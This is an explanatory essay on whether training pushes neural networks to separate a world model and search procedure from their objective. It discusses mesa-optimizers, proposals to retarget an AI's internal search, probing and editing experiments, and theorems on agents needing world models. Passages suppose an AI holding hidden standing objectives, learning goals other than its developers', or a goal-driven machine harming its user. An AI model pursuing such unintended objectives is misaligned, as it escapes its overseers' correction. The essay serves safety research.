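# Does Capability Push Neural Networks to Separate Their World Model from Their Objective?

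## What it means for a goal to be separate from knowledge

An AI system's goal is separate from its knowledge if someone could change what the system pursues without changing what it has learned about the world. This matters in AI safety because people often claim that an advanced system could understand human values very well and still not care about them. People who imagine such a system usually picture a store of knowledge, which includes human values as facts like any others, and a separate goal in which those facts play no role.

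The idea that goals are separate from knowledge is older than computers. Followers of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume distinguish sharply between belief and desire, as a 2015 Oxford University Press blog post on superintelligence explains. In their view, a belief that doesn't fit the world should change, but a desire that doesn't fit the world is not an error and can't be rationally criticized. Early writing on AI risk built this distinction into the design of the machines it imagined. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* assumes a future AI whose goals take the form of a utility function, a rule that gives each state of affairs a value. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines an Outcome Pump, a machine that steers events towards whatever scores high on a given function. The function heavily penalizes any future in which the user presses an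 Emergency Regret Button, and one future that avoids the penalty has a burning beam flatten the user before they can press it. The Pump's ability to steer events is separate from the function because the thought experiment describes a machine that takes the function as an input.

Nobody builds a separate slot for the goal into a modern neural network. It is an open question whether training for broad competence produces one anyway, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a slot.

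### How a network comes by its behaviour

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A big language model has many billions of them. Text, an image or a robot's sensor readings enter as a list of numbers. Each layer of the formula combines the numbers it receives into a new list, and the last list is the output, such as a probability for each possible next word or move. The lists in between are called activations. When a trained network runs, its activations change with every input but its weights stay fixed.

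Engineers start a neural network's weights at random values and adjust them by gradient descent rather than by hand. The loss is a single number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on some examples. The algorithm computes the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. One step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the list of weights, L is the loss and η is the step size. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times.

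In reinforcement learning, a network learns from its own attempts at a task. The environment returns a reward, a number that is high when an attempt goes well, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The result is a policy, a mapping from what a system observes (and any goal it receives) to what it does. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the policy as π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the task g and the history h of observations and actions so far.

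Training uses the reward to adjust the weights, but the finished network can run without it. The update rule does not copy the reward into the network as a goal. The loss depends only on outputs, so two networks with the same outputs get the same loss even if they work differently inside. If a network ends up storing its goal separately from its knowledge, that is a side effect of learning to produce good outputs.

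### Three agents in one building

In a simple example, a building is a ten-by-ten grid of cells, numbered 0 to 99 row by row from the north-west corner, with walls between some neighbouring cells. An agent in any cell can move north, south, east or west, but a move into a wall leaves it where it is. It must reach cell 73 by a shortest route. When two moves are equally good, it takes the one that comes first alphabetically, so each cell has exactly one right move.

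The first agent is only a table that lists one move for each cell, such as east in cell 41 and south in cell 43. The second is a neural network with two inputs, the present cell and the destination. Engineers trained it on journeys to many destinations, and its destination input is now set to 73. The third agent has a map that gives the next cell for every cell and move, a routine that searches the map for a shortest route, and a memory slot containing the number 73. The three differ in how much they store and how much they compute per step.

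All three make the same move from any given cell, so watching journeys to cell 73 from every starting point in this building gives an observer no grounds for preferring one account of how they work inside to another. To tell the three apart, the observer has to change something or look inside.

If the observer asks for cell 12, the table has no way to take the request as input. The other two agents both go there, provided the network learned that destination well, so this test does not tell them apart either. If a corridor is then blocked, someone can correct the two entries for it in the third agent's map (one for each direction), and the agent finds the detour. No one can identify such entries in the network, and it keeps trying to use the blocked corridor unless its input includes the walls.

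### Names for the parts

The third agent's map is a *world model*, meaning information in a system that predicts what follows from which action. The term is also used much more loosely. Zhu includes video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models, and distinguishes passive models, which predict what comes next, from action-conditioned ones, which predict how the environment responds to an action. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require only that a network represent the current state of the world in a nontrivial way, and leave the effects of actions to future work. In the building, "the agent is in cell 41" describes a state, but a planner needs facts that predict consequences, such as "east from 41 leads to 42." Some well-known findings concern only the state, such as the board position that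 researchers read out of a network trained on moves in the game Othello.

Li and colleagues insist that good predictions alone are not enough to show that a program has a model. A program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. The table of moves in the building is similar because it produces perfect behaviour but has no entries for where each move leads.

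A *search procedure*, or planner, takes a goal specification and returns a plan that scores well on it, as the third agent's route-finding routine does. The *objective* is whatever inside a system ranks outcomes and so determines which plans the system carries out. Here it is the 73 in the memory slot. The reward, by contrast, belongs to the training process. A *heuristic* is a learned shortcut that picks or ranks actions without working out their consequences. Each line of the table acts as a heuristic, and so does a rule such as "if the destination lies further south, try south".

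A system with a distinct world model, search procedure and objective has a *factored structure*. Real programs can be partly factored. For example, a chess engine's search over moves could in principle work for any goal on the board, but its tables of solved endgames and the shortcuts that make the search fast are designed for winning. Someone who wanted the engine to keep as many pawns as possible couldn't use most of those shortcuts and tables.

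### Four senses of separation

People who call a goal separate may mean any of four properties. A part is *recoverable* if somebody can compute it from the system's behaviour or activations, whether or not the system uses it as a part. It is *separately editable* if it can change while the other parts keep working. It is *localised* if it sits in an identifiable subset of weights, units or directions (a direction is a fixed weighted combination of activations). Machinery is *retargetable* if it pursues any goal from a wide class when given a new specification. The three agents compare as follows for the destination in the building.

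| Agent | Recoverable | Separately editable | Localised | Retargetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of moves | Yes, every route ends at 73 | No | No, it is spread over the lines | No |
| Network with destination input | Yes | Yes, at the input | At the input; further inside, unknown | Yes, for destinations it learned |
| Map, search routine and slot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table of moves has a perfectly recoverable goal and nothing else. Changing the destination means rewriting the table. If the floor has no inner walls and the destination moves from one corner to the opposite corner, every line that holds a move changes.

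Researchers usually test recoverability with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact from a network's activations. In Li and colleagues' formal version of this test, w is the state of the world, α(w) is what the network observes, and f₁(α(w)) is its activations. A simplified description φ(w) is present in the network if some simple function g, typically a linear one, satisfies g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w). The function must be simple because a more complex probe could compute the description itself. Li and colleagues add that the network has *learned* the description only if no equally simple function can compute it directly from the input. This condition matters for goals because the second agent's destination is part of its input, so recovering it from the early layers doesn't show that the agent learned it.

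Even a probe that passes these checks may have found something the network does not use. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots from images and instructions, calls a signal weakly decodable if a probe can read it in data like the probe's training data, strongly decodable if the same probe still works after someone alters the relevant facts in the input, and steerable if the model uses the signal to decide. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. On mazes, both states contain information about the whole path, yet deleting the directions the probes had found reduced performance only a little, or about as much as deleting random ones. Copying a whole state from one run into another did transfer path information, so the computation does use the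 path, but the probes had not found the directions that carry it. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), which follows fixed reading directions through training, reports that representations become readable before they gain any causal effect.

An experiment with a language model is closer to the example of the building. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, text grids of 7×7 to 15×15 cells, with the same four moves and a goal square. A two-layer probe on the model's activations correctly identified the contents of up to 75.7 per cent of cells, against 39.1 per cent for a linear probe on grids of the same size. Its top prediction for the goal's position was on average less than two steps off, even on the largest grids. The decoded maps were also consistent with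 many of the model's mistakes, since on average 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one.

The probes could therefore recover the goal's approximate location. To test whether editing the map would change the model's choice of move, the experimenters took activations from runs in which the goal or the agent stood elsewhere and pasted them into the original run. Replacing one layer at a time at the tokens where the probes had read the map did not change the choice. It changed only when they replaced all layers at once, and then only at the tokens that spell out the grid or at the token just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is nearly the same as showing the model a different grid. The experimenters call these trials preliminary, and a more targeted edit might still work.

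A goal can also be editable without being localised. Suppose the third agent's programmer replaces the memory slot with a hundred numbers scattered through the program, and the agent's destination is the last two digits of their sum. The 73 is no longer stored in any one place, and knowing any ninety-nine of the numbers doesn't narrow down the destination. But adding 5 to any one of them sends the agent to cell 78.

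In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a fact in a language model is best edited where it is stored. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completes correctly. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, in which they scrambled the words for the subject ("the Space Needle") so that the right answer ("Seattle") became improbable, restored the internal states at a few neighbouring layers, and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. They then edited the weights at a chosen layer to replace the fact with a false one. If facts are best edited where they are stored, strong tracing effects should go with successful edits. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the editing method's default, and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and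 adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent. One plausible reading is that an edit can override a fact later in the computation without removing it. The same could happen with a goal, so a system that behaved as if it had a new objective could still contain the old one. The experiment tested only facts, though, in a model that is small by present standards.

Retargetability is the most demanding of the four. If the first agent had a second table, for cell 12, and a switch to select between the two, its goal would be localised in the switch and separately editable, but the agent still could not be sent to the other 98 cells. Even an agent with a genuine map can fail to be retargetable. If it learns the map only from its own journeys to cell 73, it sees just one of the four moves in each cell. It has visited every cell and tried every direction somewhere, but a route to cell 12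 requires combinations of cell and move that it has never tried. *AnyGoal* (2026) tested a diverse set of learned world models in this kind of situation, where a new goal recombines familiar states and actions, and found that they had difficulty. It does not conclude that a model must see every combination. A network could fill in the missing entries if it had learned what "north" does in general, but not if it had learned only the habits of the agent it watched.

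One proposal for making AI systems safe would need several of these properties together. The Alignment Forum post *the pointer resolution problem* describes the proposal as identifying the system's internal concept of what people want, identifying an internal search process that accepts any goal, and making the concept that process's target. The concept would have to be recoverable. The search process would have to be retargetable and localised well enough to find, and its goal would have to be editable. The post warns that the concepts could turn out very fuzzy.

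### Goal inputs and standing objectives

The 73 that somebody types into the second agent is a *goal input*, a goal supplied from outside at run time. A prompt to a language model is another. A *standing objective* is a goal stored in the system's weights that it brings to every situation. The claim that an AI could understand human values without caring about them is about standing objectives. We can learn little about what else a system pursues from how easily it accepts new instructions. Suppose the second agent goes wherever anyone sends it, but detours through the canteen whenever the canteen is within three cells of its route. It would be retargetable by any reasonable test and would still have a standing objective that no user gave it.

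Arghal and colleagues saw a mild version of this. In one set of grids they placed a key that opened nothing. Their model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of them, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, one of them past a useless key, and the model picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time. It succeeded in 71.4 per cent of runs there, compared with 75.5 per cent on the same grid without a key. They conjecture that the goal in the prompt competed with associations from training, where keys in games usually mean progress.

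It is doubtful that such a pull counts as a standing objective. It may be only a heuristic that moves the agent towards the nearest key without ranking outcomes. An agent with an objective about keys would presumably also unlock a door or take a long detour to reach one, and the experiment did not test for either.

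## The argument that training favours a reusable search procedure

Training depends only on a network's outputs, and the table of moves and the agent with a map give the same outputs for journeys to cell 73. Anyone who expects training to produce something like the map agent therefore needs to explain why gradient descent would find it more easily than the table. The usual reason is size, since a table needs another set of entries for each new goal, while one map and one search routine work for all of them.

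Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the argument its standard form. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective that it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because it runs no search. Gradient descent is one, since it searches through settings of the weights, and a trained network that is also an optimizer is a *mesa-optimizer*. John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) and a follow-up post go further and predict a search procedure that accepts new goals. Put together, the argument has four premises:

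1. Training favours compact policies, meaning ones that take little information to specify.
2. A system that faces varied problems needs a general method, and search is a compact one.
3. The heuristics that make search fast depend on the environment more than on the goal, so they still work when the goal changes.
4. Search solves a hard problem by running itself on smaller ones, so it has to accept new goals anyway.

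Hubinger and colleagues base their argument on the compactness of search and the variety of tasks it can handle, and they conclude only that training may well produce a mesa-optimizer. The mesa-optimizer's search might work for only one objective. Wentworth needs the further claims about heuristics and subproblems to argue that the search machinery would also work for other goals.

### A count for the building

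In the ten-by-ten building, the table needs 100 entries per destination, or 10,000 for all 100 destinations. The map needs 400 entries, one for each cell and move, plus a short search routine that takes up the space of r entries however many destinations there are. For k destinations, the table therefore needs 100k entries and the map agent needs 400 + r. The table is smaller for up to four destinations, and the map agent is smaller for five or more, provided r is less than 100.

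The entries differ in size, though. A table entry specifies one of four moves, which takes 2 bits, and a map entry specifies one of 100 cells, which takes 7. Counted in bits, the table stays smaller up to 14 destinations. But the map can be stored more compactly. A move east adds 1 to the cell number and a move south adds 10, unless there is a wall, so the map only has to record which of the 180 pairs of neighbouring cells have a wall between them. That takes 180 bits, less than the 200 bits of a table for a single destination, but the map agent also has to store the routine and the rule for moves. If those took 1,000 bits, the map agent would be smaller from six destinations on.

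Search takes longer, however. The table agent needs one lookup per move, while a routine that explores outwards from the agent's cell, without repeating any cell, may have to check all 400 transitions before it finds a route. It can then store and follow that route, but it has to search again for each new destination. A cruder routine that lists whole sequences of moves is impractical even on this grid. Without inner walls, opposite corners are 18 moves apart, and there are 4¹⁸, or about 69 billion, sequences of that length.

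### Compactness and computing time

Search saves storage and costs time, so it matters which of the two is scarce when gradient descent trains a network. Hubinger and colleagues emphasise storage. They regard a mesa-optimizer as a compressed version of the policy it carries out, because the network stores a way of working out the moves instead of the moves themselves. Their example is a network that always receives the same long maze and must output a path through it. Listing every turn takes a lot of information, and a general maze-solving algorithm takes fairly little. If training selected strongly for short descriptions, it might therefore find a program that solves all mazes, even though it had only ever seen one. (The saving is large here because the maze is part of the input. In the building an agent sees only which cell it is in, so it has to store the map as well.)

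Engineers sometimes push training towards short descriptions by adding a penalty or by designing the network to use the same weights in several places. Hubinger and colleagues cite evidence that networks tend to fit simple functions even without such help. Wentworth explains this tendency by counting the settings of a network's weights that implement each policy. In a network of 30 weights, each either 0 or 1, a policy that fixes the values of 20 weights leaves 10 free, so 2¹⁰ (1,024) settings implement it. A simpler policy that fixes only 10 weights is implemented by about a million settings. Other things being equal, training from a random start is more likely to end up in the larger set.

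Ivan Vendrov objects that a short program can take a lot of computation to run. The shortest program for sorting a list may be one that shuffles it until it happens to come out in order, which is too slow to be practical. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a computation of fixed size. In Vendrov's illustration, the network has at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Using some of that computation for search leaves less for better shortcuts, and Vendrov doubts that gradient descent's preference for short descriptions is nearly strong enough to make up for this.

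Hubinger and colleagues had already conceded much of the objection. They expect a penalty on description length to favour mesa-optimizers and a penalty on running time to work against them, because limited running time makes it more useful to compute shortcuts during training. They also point out that a brain's structure has to be compressible because genes specify it only indirectly, a bottleneck that deep learning lacks because gradient descent sets every weight directly. The dispute is therefore about the strength of two opposing pressures, and nobody in it measures either.

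A more specific worry is that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, may not have enough time to search. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) explains that information in a transformer only moves upwards through a fixed stack of layers. This puts a hard limit on the number of serial steps behind each predicted word, and an algorithm that needs more steps won't fit, however short its description. But the limit applies to each prediction separately, so a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can take many more steps, since each word it writes becomes part of its next input. Hubinger and colleagues expected something like this to matter, because a system that can save and recall intermediate results has more time to search. This search would happen partly in the text, though, and might look nothing like a routine stored in the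 weights.

Wentworth's reply to Vendrov is largely about the meaning of "search". Vendrov uses the word for a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best, while Wentworth uses it for anything that turns goals from a fairly wide class into good plans. For example, someone planning a trip to the shops finds a free hour, then chooses a shop close to where they will be, and works out the exact route later. Wentworth counts this as search, although the shopper evaluates hardly any complete plans. Vendrov's objection is strong if a network would have to list 69 billion sequences of moves, but much weaker if the network can plan as the shopper does.

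A drawback of the wider definition is that it also covers a table with 10,000 entries, which takes in any destination in the building and returns a route. Only the table's size distinguishes it from what the argument predicts, so the argument depends heavily on the premise about compactness, which is the one Vendrov disputes.

### Varied problems

Hubinger and colleagues support the premise about variety with a small model. They measure the work of optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training has P bits to spend, and the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Building a search routine that can do x bits of work whenever it runs costs f(x) bits of training. The rest of the budget goes into ready-made responses, and the N situations have to share it. Each situation then gets a total of

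(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and the best x is the one that makes this total largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives f′(x) = N. In words, training should go on improving the search routine until one more bit of search costs N bits of training.

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x² (both are arbitrary choices). With one situation, the best x is half a bit, so nearly the whole budget goes into ready-made responses. With 100 situations, the best x is 50, and each situation gets 125 bits, compared with 100 without search. With 200 situations, the entire budget goes into the search routine.

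Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and list several of its simplifications. The most doubtful is that every situation needs a completely distinct policy, so nothing the network learns for one situation helps in the next. Real heuristics often carry over. In the building without inner walls, for example, an agent can go east if the destination lies further east, otherwise north if it lies further north, otherwise south if it lies further south, and otherwise west. This rule gives the right move for all 9,900 pairs of different cells, including the alphabetical tie-breaks. It is general and compact, and it uses no map or search.

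So varied problems favour search only if they are also too irregular for a short rule to capture, as when the building has many inner walls. Vendrov agrees that gradient descent might well produce an inner search process in randomly generated mazes, where there are few shortcuts to learn.

Even when search would be best, gradient descent may not find it, because each small step has to lower the loss, at least roughly. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves anything. They also observe that developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it once, which seems to favour ready-made heuristics. As counterevidence, they cite chess, Go and shogi, where the best programs of the time combined learned heuristics with a tree search that engineers had written by hand. These programs show that search is useful, but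 are weaker evidence that training would discover it. However, researchers have since found signs of planning in game-playing networks that had no built-in search.

Another gap between this model and Wentworth's conclusion is that N counts situations rather than goals. A chess program encounters an enormous variety of positions, but its goal is the same in all of them. Training on that variety could produce an excellent search procedure in which every part assumes that the goal is to win.

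### Heuristics and the choice of goal

Whether such a procedure could serve another goal depends on the kind of heuristics it uses. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, argued about this with Wentworth in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Shah began his objection by pointing out that a model that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then the quality of the plan it chooses depends mostly on which plans it generated.

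Singling out one plan among 10¹⁰⁰ takes about 332 bits of information, and choosing the best of a million candidates provides about 20 of them. The other 312 have to come from the part of the network that generated the candidates. If that part learned to generate plans for the old goal, a final comparison based on a new goal would only select the least unsuitable of them.

Wentworth answered that Shah seemed to have brute force in mind, and mentioned A*, a standard method for finding shortest routes. For every cell n that it has reached, A* adds g(n), the number of moves it took to get there, to h(n), an estimate of the moves still needed, called the heuristic. It always continues from the cell with the lowest sum. Without a good heuristic, A* is little better than exploring in all directions.

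One way to get an estimate is *problem relaxation*, which means dropping some of the constraints and using the solution to the easier problem as a guide to the original one. In a maze, the obvious constraints to drop are the walls. On a grid with four moves, the shortest route without walls is the number of rows between two cells plus the number of columns. From cell 41 to cell 73, that is 3 + 2, or 5. Putting the walls back can't shorten the route, so the estimate is never too high, which guarantees that A* returns a shortest route.

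Suppose the agent in cell 41 can move in all four directions. The cells to the east and south have a sum of 1 + 4 = 5, and those to the north and west have 1 + 6 = 7. A* explores east and south first, and turns to north and west only if walls have raised every remaining sum to at least 7. If the destination changes to cell 12, the same formula gives an estimate of 3 + 1 = 4 from cell 41, so the agent does not have to learn a new heuristic.

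Wentworth thinks this is typical. An environment imposes the same constraints on many goals, so heuristics that come from those constraints are useful for many goals. For example, someone short of time benefits from looking for a free slot first, whether they are arranging a meeting or a holiday. NicholasKees and janus make the same point with long-distance trips, most of which involve booking a flight and getting to the airport, whatever the destination.

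Shah was not persuaded. He considers A* heuristics very specific to their setting and goal, and expects that they would have to be even more specific in a system that outperforms people. The two may have different ranges of goals in mind. The row-and-column estimate works for all 100 destinations because each goal is to reach a certain cell. It does not help an agent that has to visit as many cells as possible in thirty moves, or stay out of someone's sight. Relaxation could produce a heuristic for those goals too, but only in a network that had learned how to relax a problem rather than just the row-and-column formula.

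Another commenter gave the counterexample of Stockfish, a chess engine whose shortcuts mostly help only with winning. It would need separate training to become equally good at, say, keeping its pawns. The commenter claims more generally that the best methods for a given amount of computation tend to be specialised, and that specialisation multiplies speed rather than adding a little to it. By the same reasoning, a system could have a good concept of human values and still be bad at estimating how its actions affect them in the long run.

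One reply in the thread was that systems this specialised would not be the general ones that people worry about. The other was that a retargeted system might pursue human values inefficiently and still do well enough, as long as it didn't have to compete with unaltered systems. The commenter thought even moderate competition would be a problem, because the gap between retargeted and unaltered systems could be as large as the one between modern deep learning and earlier methods.

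Stockfish is a somewhat unfair test, because its developers had no reason to give it heuristics for other goals. But it does confirm that a program can face millions of different positions and still have machinery that is good for only one purpose.

### What it costs to keep other goals possible

Beren Millidge generalises the point in *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023). The title refers to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with any final goal. The version on the LessWrong forum distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that somebody could build a capable system for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, which means that a single system could switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. Millidge claims that only the second is expensive. One reader replied that the thesis had only ever been about what is possible,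 in which case an argument about expense does not count against it.

Millidge points out that running a full planner at every step takes a great deal of computation. Many reinforcement learning systems therefore *amortise* planning by doing it during training and storing the results as habits or as estimates of how promising each situation is. Those results depend on the reward, so a policy learned for one reward function may be very bad for another.

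The world model can become specialised in the same way. A network trained only on reward need not learn facts that don't affect that reward, and nobody can later recover from it facts it hasn't learned. To reach cell 73 from anywhere, for example, an agent needs only 99 of the 400 entries in the map agent's map, one for each cell other than the destination. The other 301 become useful only if its destination changes.

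Millidge concludes that full factoring is one end of a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency, and that there is no reason to treat it as the default. People and current networks fall somewhere in between. This fits the count for the building, where the table is smaller for a few destinations and the map is smaller for many. Millidge's conclusion doesn't refute Wentworth, because neither of them knows how many goals a highly capable system would have to serve, or how steep the trade-off is at that level. One reader of the forum version suggested that large general-purpose models have limited flexibility, in that they can pursue any goal that someone in their training data might plausibly have. Language models constantly get new goals in their prompts, so they are far from the single-destination case.

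### Subproblems as new goals

Shah asked Wentworth why gradient descent wouldn't fill a system with heuristics for its objective if the system's search only ever serves that one objective. Wentworth answered that even such a system needs to pursue many goals along the way. A planner looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento and then for one from Sacramento to Seattle. Since both are also route problems, a single routine that accepts any two places is more compact than a separate routine for each, so the routine ends up retargetable even though the overall destination never changes. NicholasKees and janus agree that systems trained for one target would have this incentive.

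The answer is good because it does not require training to involve varied goals. However, as NicholasKees and janus also point out, it has a weakness in transformers, whose layers do not share weights. If a prediction requires the same subroutine five times in a row, the network has to learn it separately in five places. Reusing a routine within one prediction then saves little or no space, so the premise about compactness gives no reason to expect such reuse. Reuse does save space when a model writes out its reasoning, because the same weights run again for every word.

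Subproblems also come from a limited range. In the building, every subproblem is getting from one cell to another. A routine trained on those would accept any cell as a goal, but it might not accept "avoid the canteen", let alone anything as complicated as what people value. The argument makes it more likely that a capable system has machinery for a wide class of goals, but that class is limited to goals that were useful as steps towards something else during training.

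### Retargeting the outermost call

When a routine runs itself on subproblems, each run is a call. The *outermost call* has the overall goal, and the subcalls have goals that matter only until their subproblems are solved. If the map agent has to get from cell 5 to cell 73 and the only way through is a door at cell 45, the outermost call has 73 as its target. One subcall finds a route to 45, and another finds a route from there to 73. To send the agent to cell 12 instead, someone should change only the outermost call's target. If they wrote 12 into every call, a subcall meant to find a route to a door would look for a route to cell 12 again, and the problem would never get smaller.

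Wentworth's proposal for making AI systems safe, "Just Retarget the Search", relies on this distinction. The plan, from *the pointer resolution problem*, is to make the system's search target its own concept of what people want. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* states two assumptions behind it. The first is that the system has learned a concept that would make a suitable target, such as human values or what the user intends. The second is that the argument about mesa-optimizers is correct and the system has a search procedure that accepts new goals. Wentworth claims that if both hold, the plan would eliminate the problem of *inner alignment*, which is that a network may learn an objective other than the one its developers trained it on. The developers would still have to choose a good target.

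Wentworth acknowledges that engineers would probably have to build the target from the system's concepts, because they would not find it there ready-made. They would also need to repeat the procedure during training, while the search was only partly formed. He doubts that the plan is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also raises the possibility that a system without a retargetable search would not be so dangerous.

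Shah prefers safety methods that would still be somewhat useful if researchers could read only part of a network. He also questioned the proposal to take a system that sets itself subgoals and replace the part that decides what to search for next with a fixed concept. If the system would work just as well afterwards, he asked, why hadn't gradient descent already done the same thing with the concept of reward? The discussion never quite settled this question. Wentworth replied that only the outermost call to the search procedure would change, and Shah then agreed that a network could plausibly have this architecture and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training domains, with search in a minor role.

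Shah's question matters because none of the four premises is about where the outermost goal comes from. That goal might be stored in one place, like the number in the map agent's memory slot. Or it might arise jointly from many habits, each of which starts a search for something different in the situations that trigger it. The search procedure would then be retargetable, but there would be no single persistent objective to replace.

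Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether someone who had complete knowledge of an adult's brain, and could edit it, could easily retarget that person. Shah expected not. Wentworth thought they basically could, though the edited person would pursue the one target far more single-mindedly than a normal human does. As evidence that people have a retargetable search process, he listed tasks that an acquaintance called Benito had to do at work, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. The list shows that Benito can pursue many different goals that other people give him, but it is much weaker evidence that what he himself cares about is stored where someone editing his brain could get at it.

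## Whether a capable agent must contain a world model

A search procedure needs a world model to search, and the argument from compactness makes it plausible, though not certain, that training produces both. Another kind of argument concerns the world model alone. Several authors have tried to prove that any agent that performs well enough must have one, whatever its design.

### The good regulator theorem

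The best-known attempt is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). It considers a regulator that responds to events in a system, as an airport's control tower responds to the positions of aircraft. An event s and a response r together determine an outcome z. The regulator is optimal if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, meaning it minimises their entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

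All of an optimal regulator's responses to the same event must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, the regulator could make the outcomes more predictable by using the response whose outcome is already more common slightly more often, so it would not be optimal. It therefore loses nothing by always choosing the same response to an event, and the simplest optimal regulator is a mapping that assigns one response to each event.

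Conant and Ashby call such a mapping a model of the system. By that standard, even the table of moves is a model of the building, because it assigns one move to each cell. They also concede that an optimal regulator need not be a model even in this sense if it is needlessly complex, for example because it chooses at random between equally good responses.

The word "good" is misleading too. A commenter on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2021 post by John Wentworth, imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. The theorem counts a regulator that does nothing as good, because the streets end up equally filthy every time. A regulator that fights the garbage does worse by this standard, because it succeeds only some of the time and so its outcomes vary. Others replied that "good" only meant good at keeping outcomes regular, and that outcomes can be defined so that minimising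 their entropy amounts to maximising some measure of value. Neither reply helps with the main problem, the definition of a model.

Wentworth wrote in his post that the paper might have the most misleading title and summary he had ever seen in mathematics. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definition of an internal model covers systems that don't use one, so the theorem is not even evidence that agents need one. Li and colleagues add that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a version in which every good regulator has a model, but the model may be trivial, and whether a system has one depends partly on how an observer chooses to interpret it.

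Wentworth repairs the theorem by adding a second input that arrives later and determines the task, so the system has to store information before it knows what it will need. If every difference in the world would change the best response to some possible task, an optimal system must store everything its data reveal about the world. This is a much better reason to expect a world model, but it depends on the variety of tasks, since an agent that only ever goes to cell 73 can manage with a table.

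### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result of this kind for agents that receive goals as inputs. They wanted to settle an old dispute over whether intelligent behavior requires an internal model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently by continually observing and reacting, without representing the world internally. Many modern agents are *model-free* in a related sense, since their designers train them to act well without building in a component that predicts the effects of actions.

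The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent can always observe the current one. After action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. A world model is a set of estimates P̂ of these probabilities, one for each combination of s, a and s′.

The simplest goals are to bring about a state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these in a fixed order, and "or" can join several sequences into one goal. The *depth* of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence, so "reach cell 12, then reach cell 73" has depth 2. The agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed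 half the time, an agent with δ = 0.04 has to succeed at least 48 per cent of the time.

For any such agent, the policy alone determines estimates that satisfy

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, the error is at most about 0.10 at depth 50 and about 0.03 at depth 500. A high failure rate weakens the bound, but greater depth can make up for it. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on all goals up to depth 501, the estimates are still within 0.1 of the true values.

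The bound is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.01, the bound at depth 50 is about 0.02, twice P, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen at all. But if an action always or never leads to a given state, the bound is zero and the estimate is exact.

### Extracting the model with either-or goals

The proof gives a procedure for finding the probabilities. Suppose a door in the building sticks, so that moving east from cell 41 succeeds with a probability of 0.3 and otherwise leaves the agent in place. Someone who doesn't know this number can give the agent, in some other cell, a goal with two alternatives:

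- move north first, then go to cell 41 and try the door ten times, with at most k successes;
- move south first, then do the same, with more than k successes.

The agent's first move commits it to one alternative, and after that the outcome depends on the door, so the best agent chooses the more probable alternative. The chance of at most two successes in ten is 38 per cent, and of at most three, 65 per cent. The best agent therefore moves south for k = 0, 1 and 2, and north from k = 3 onwards. Dividing the switching point by the number of attempts gives 3/10, which is the right answer.

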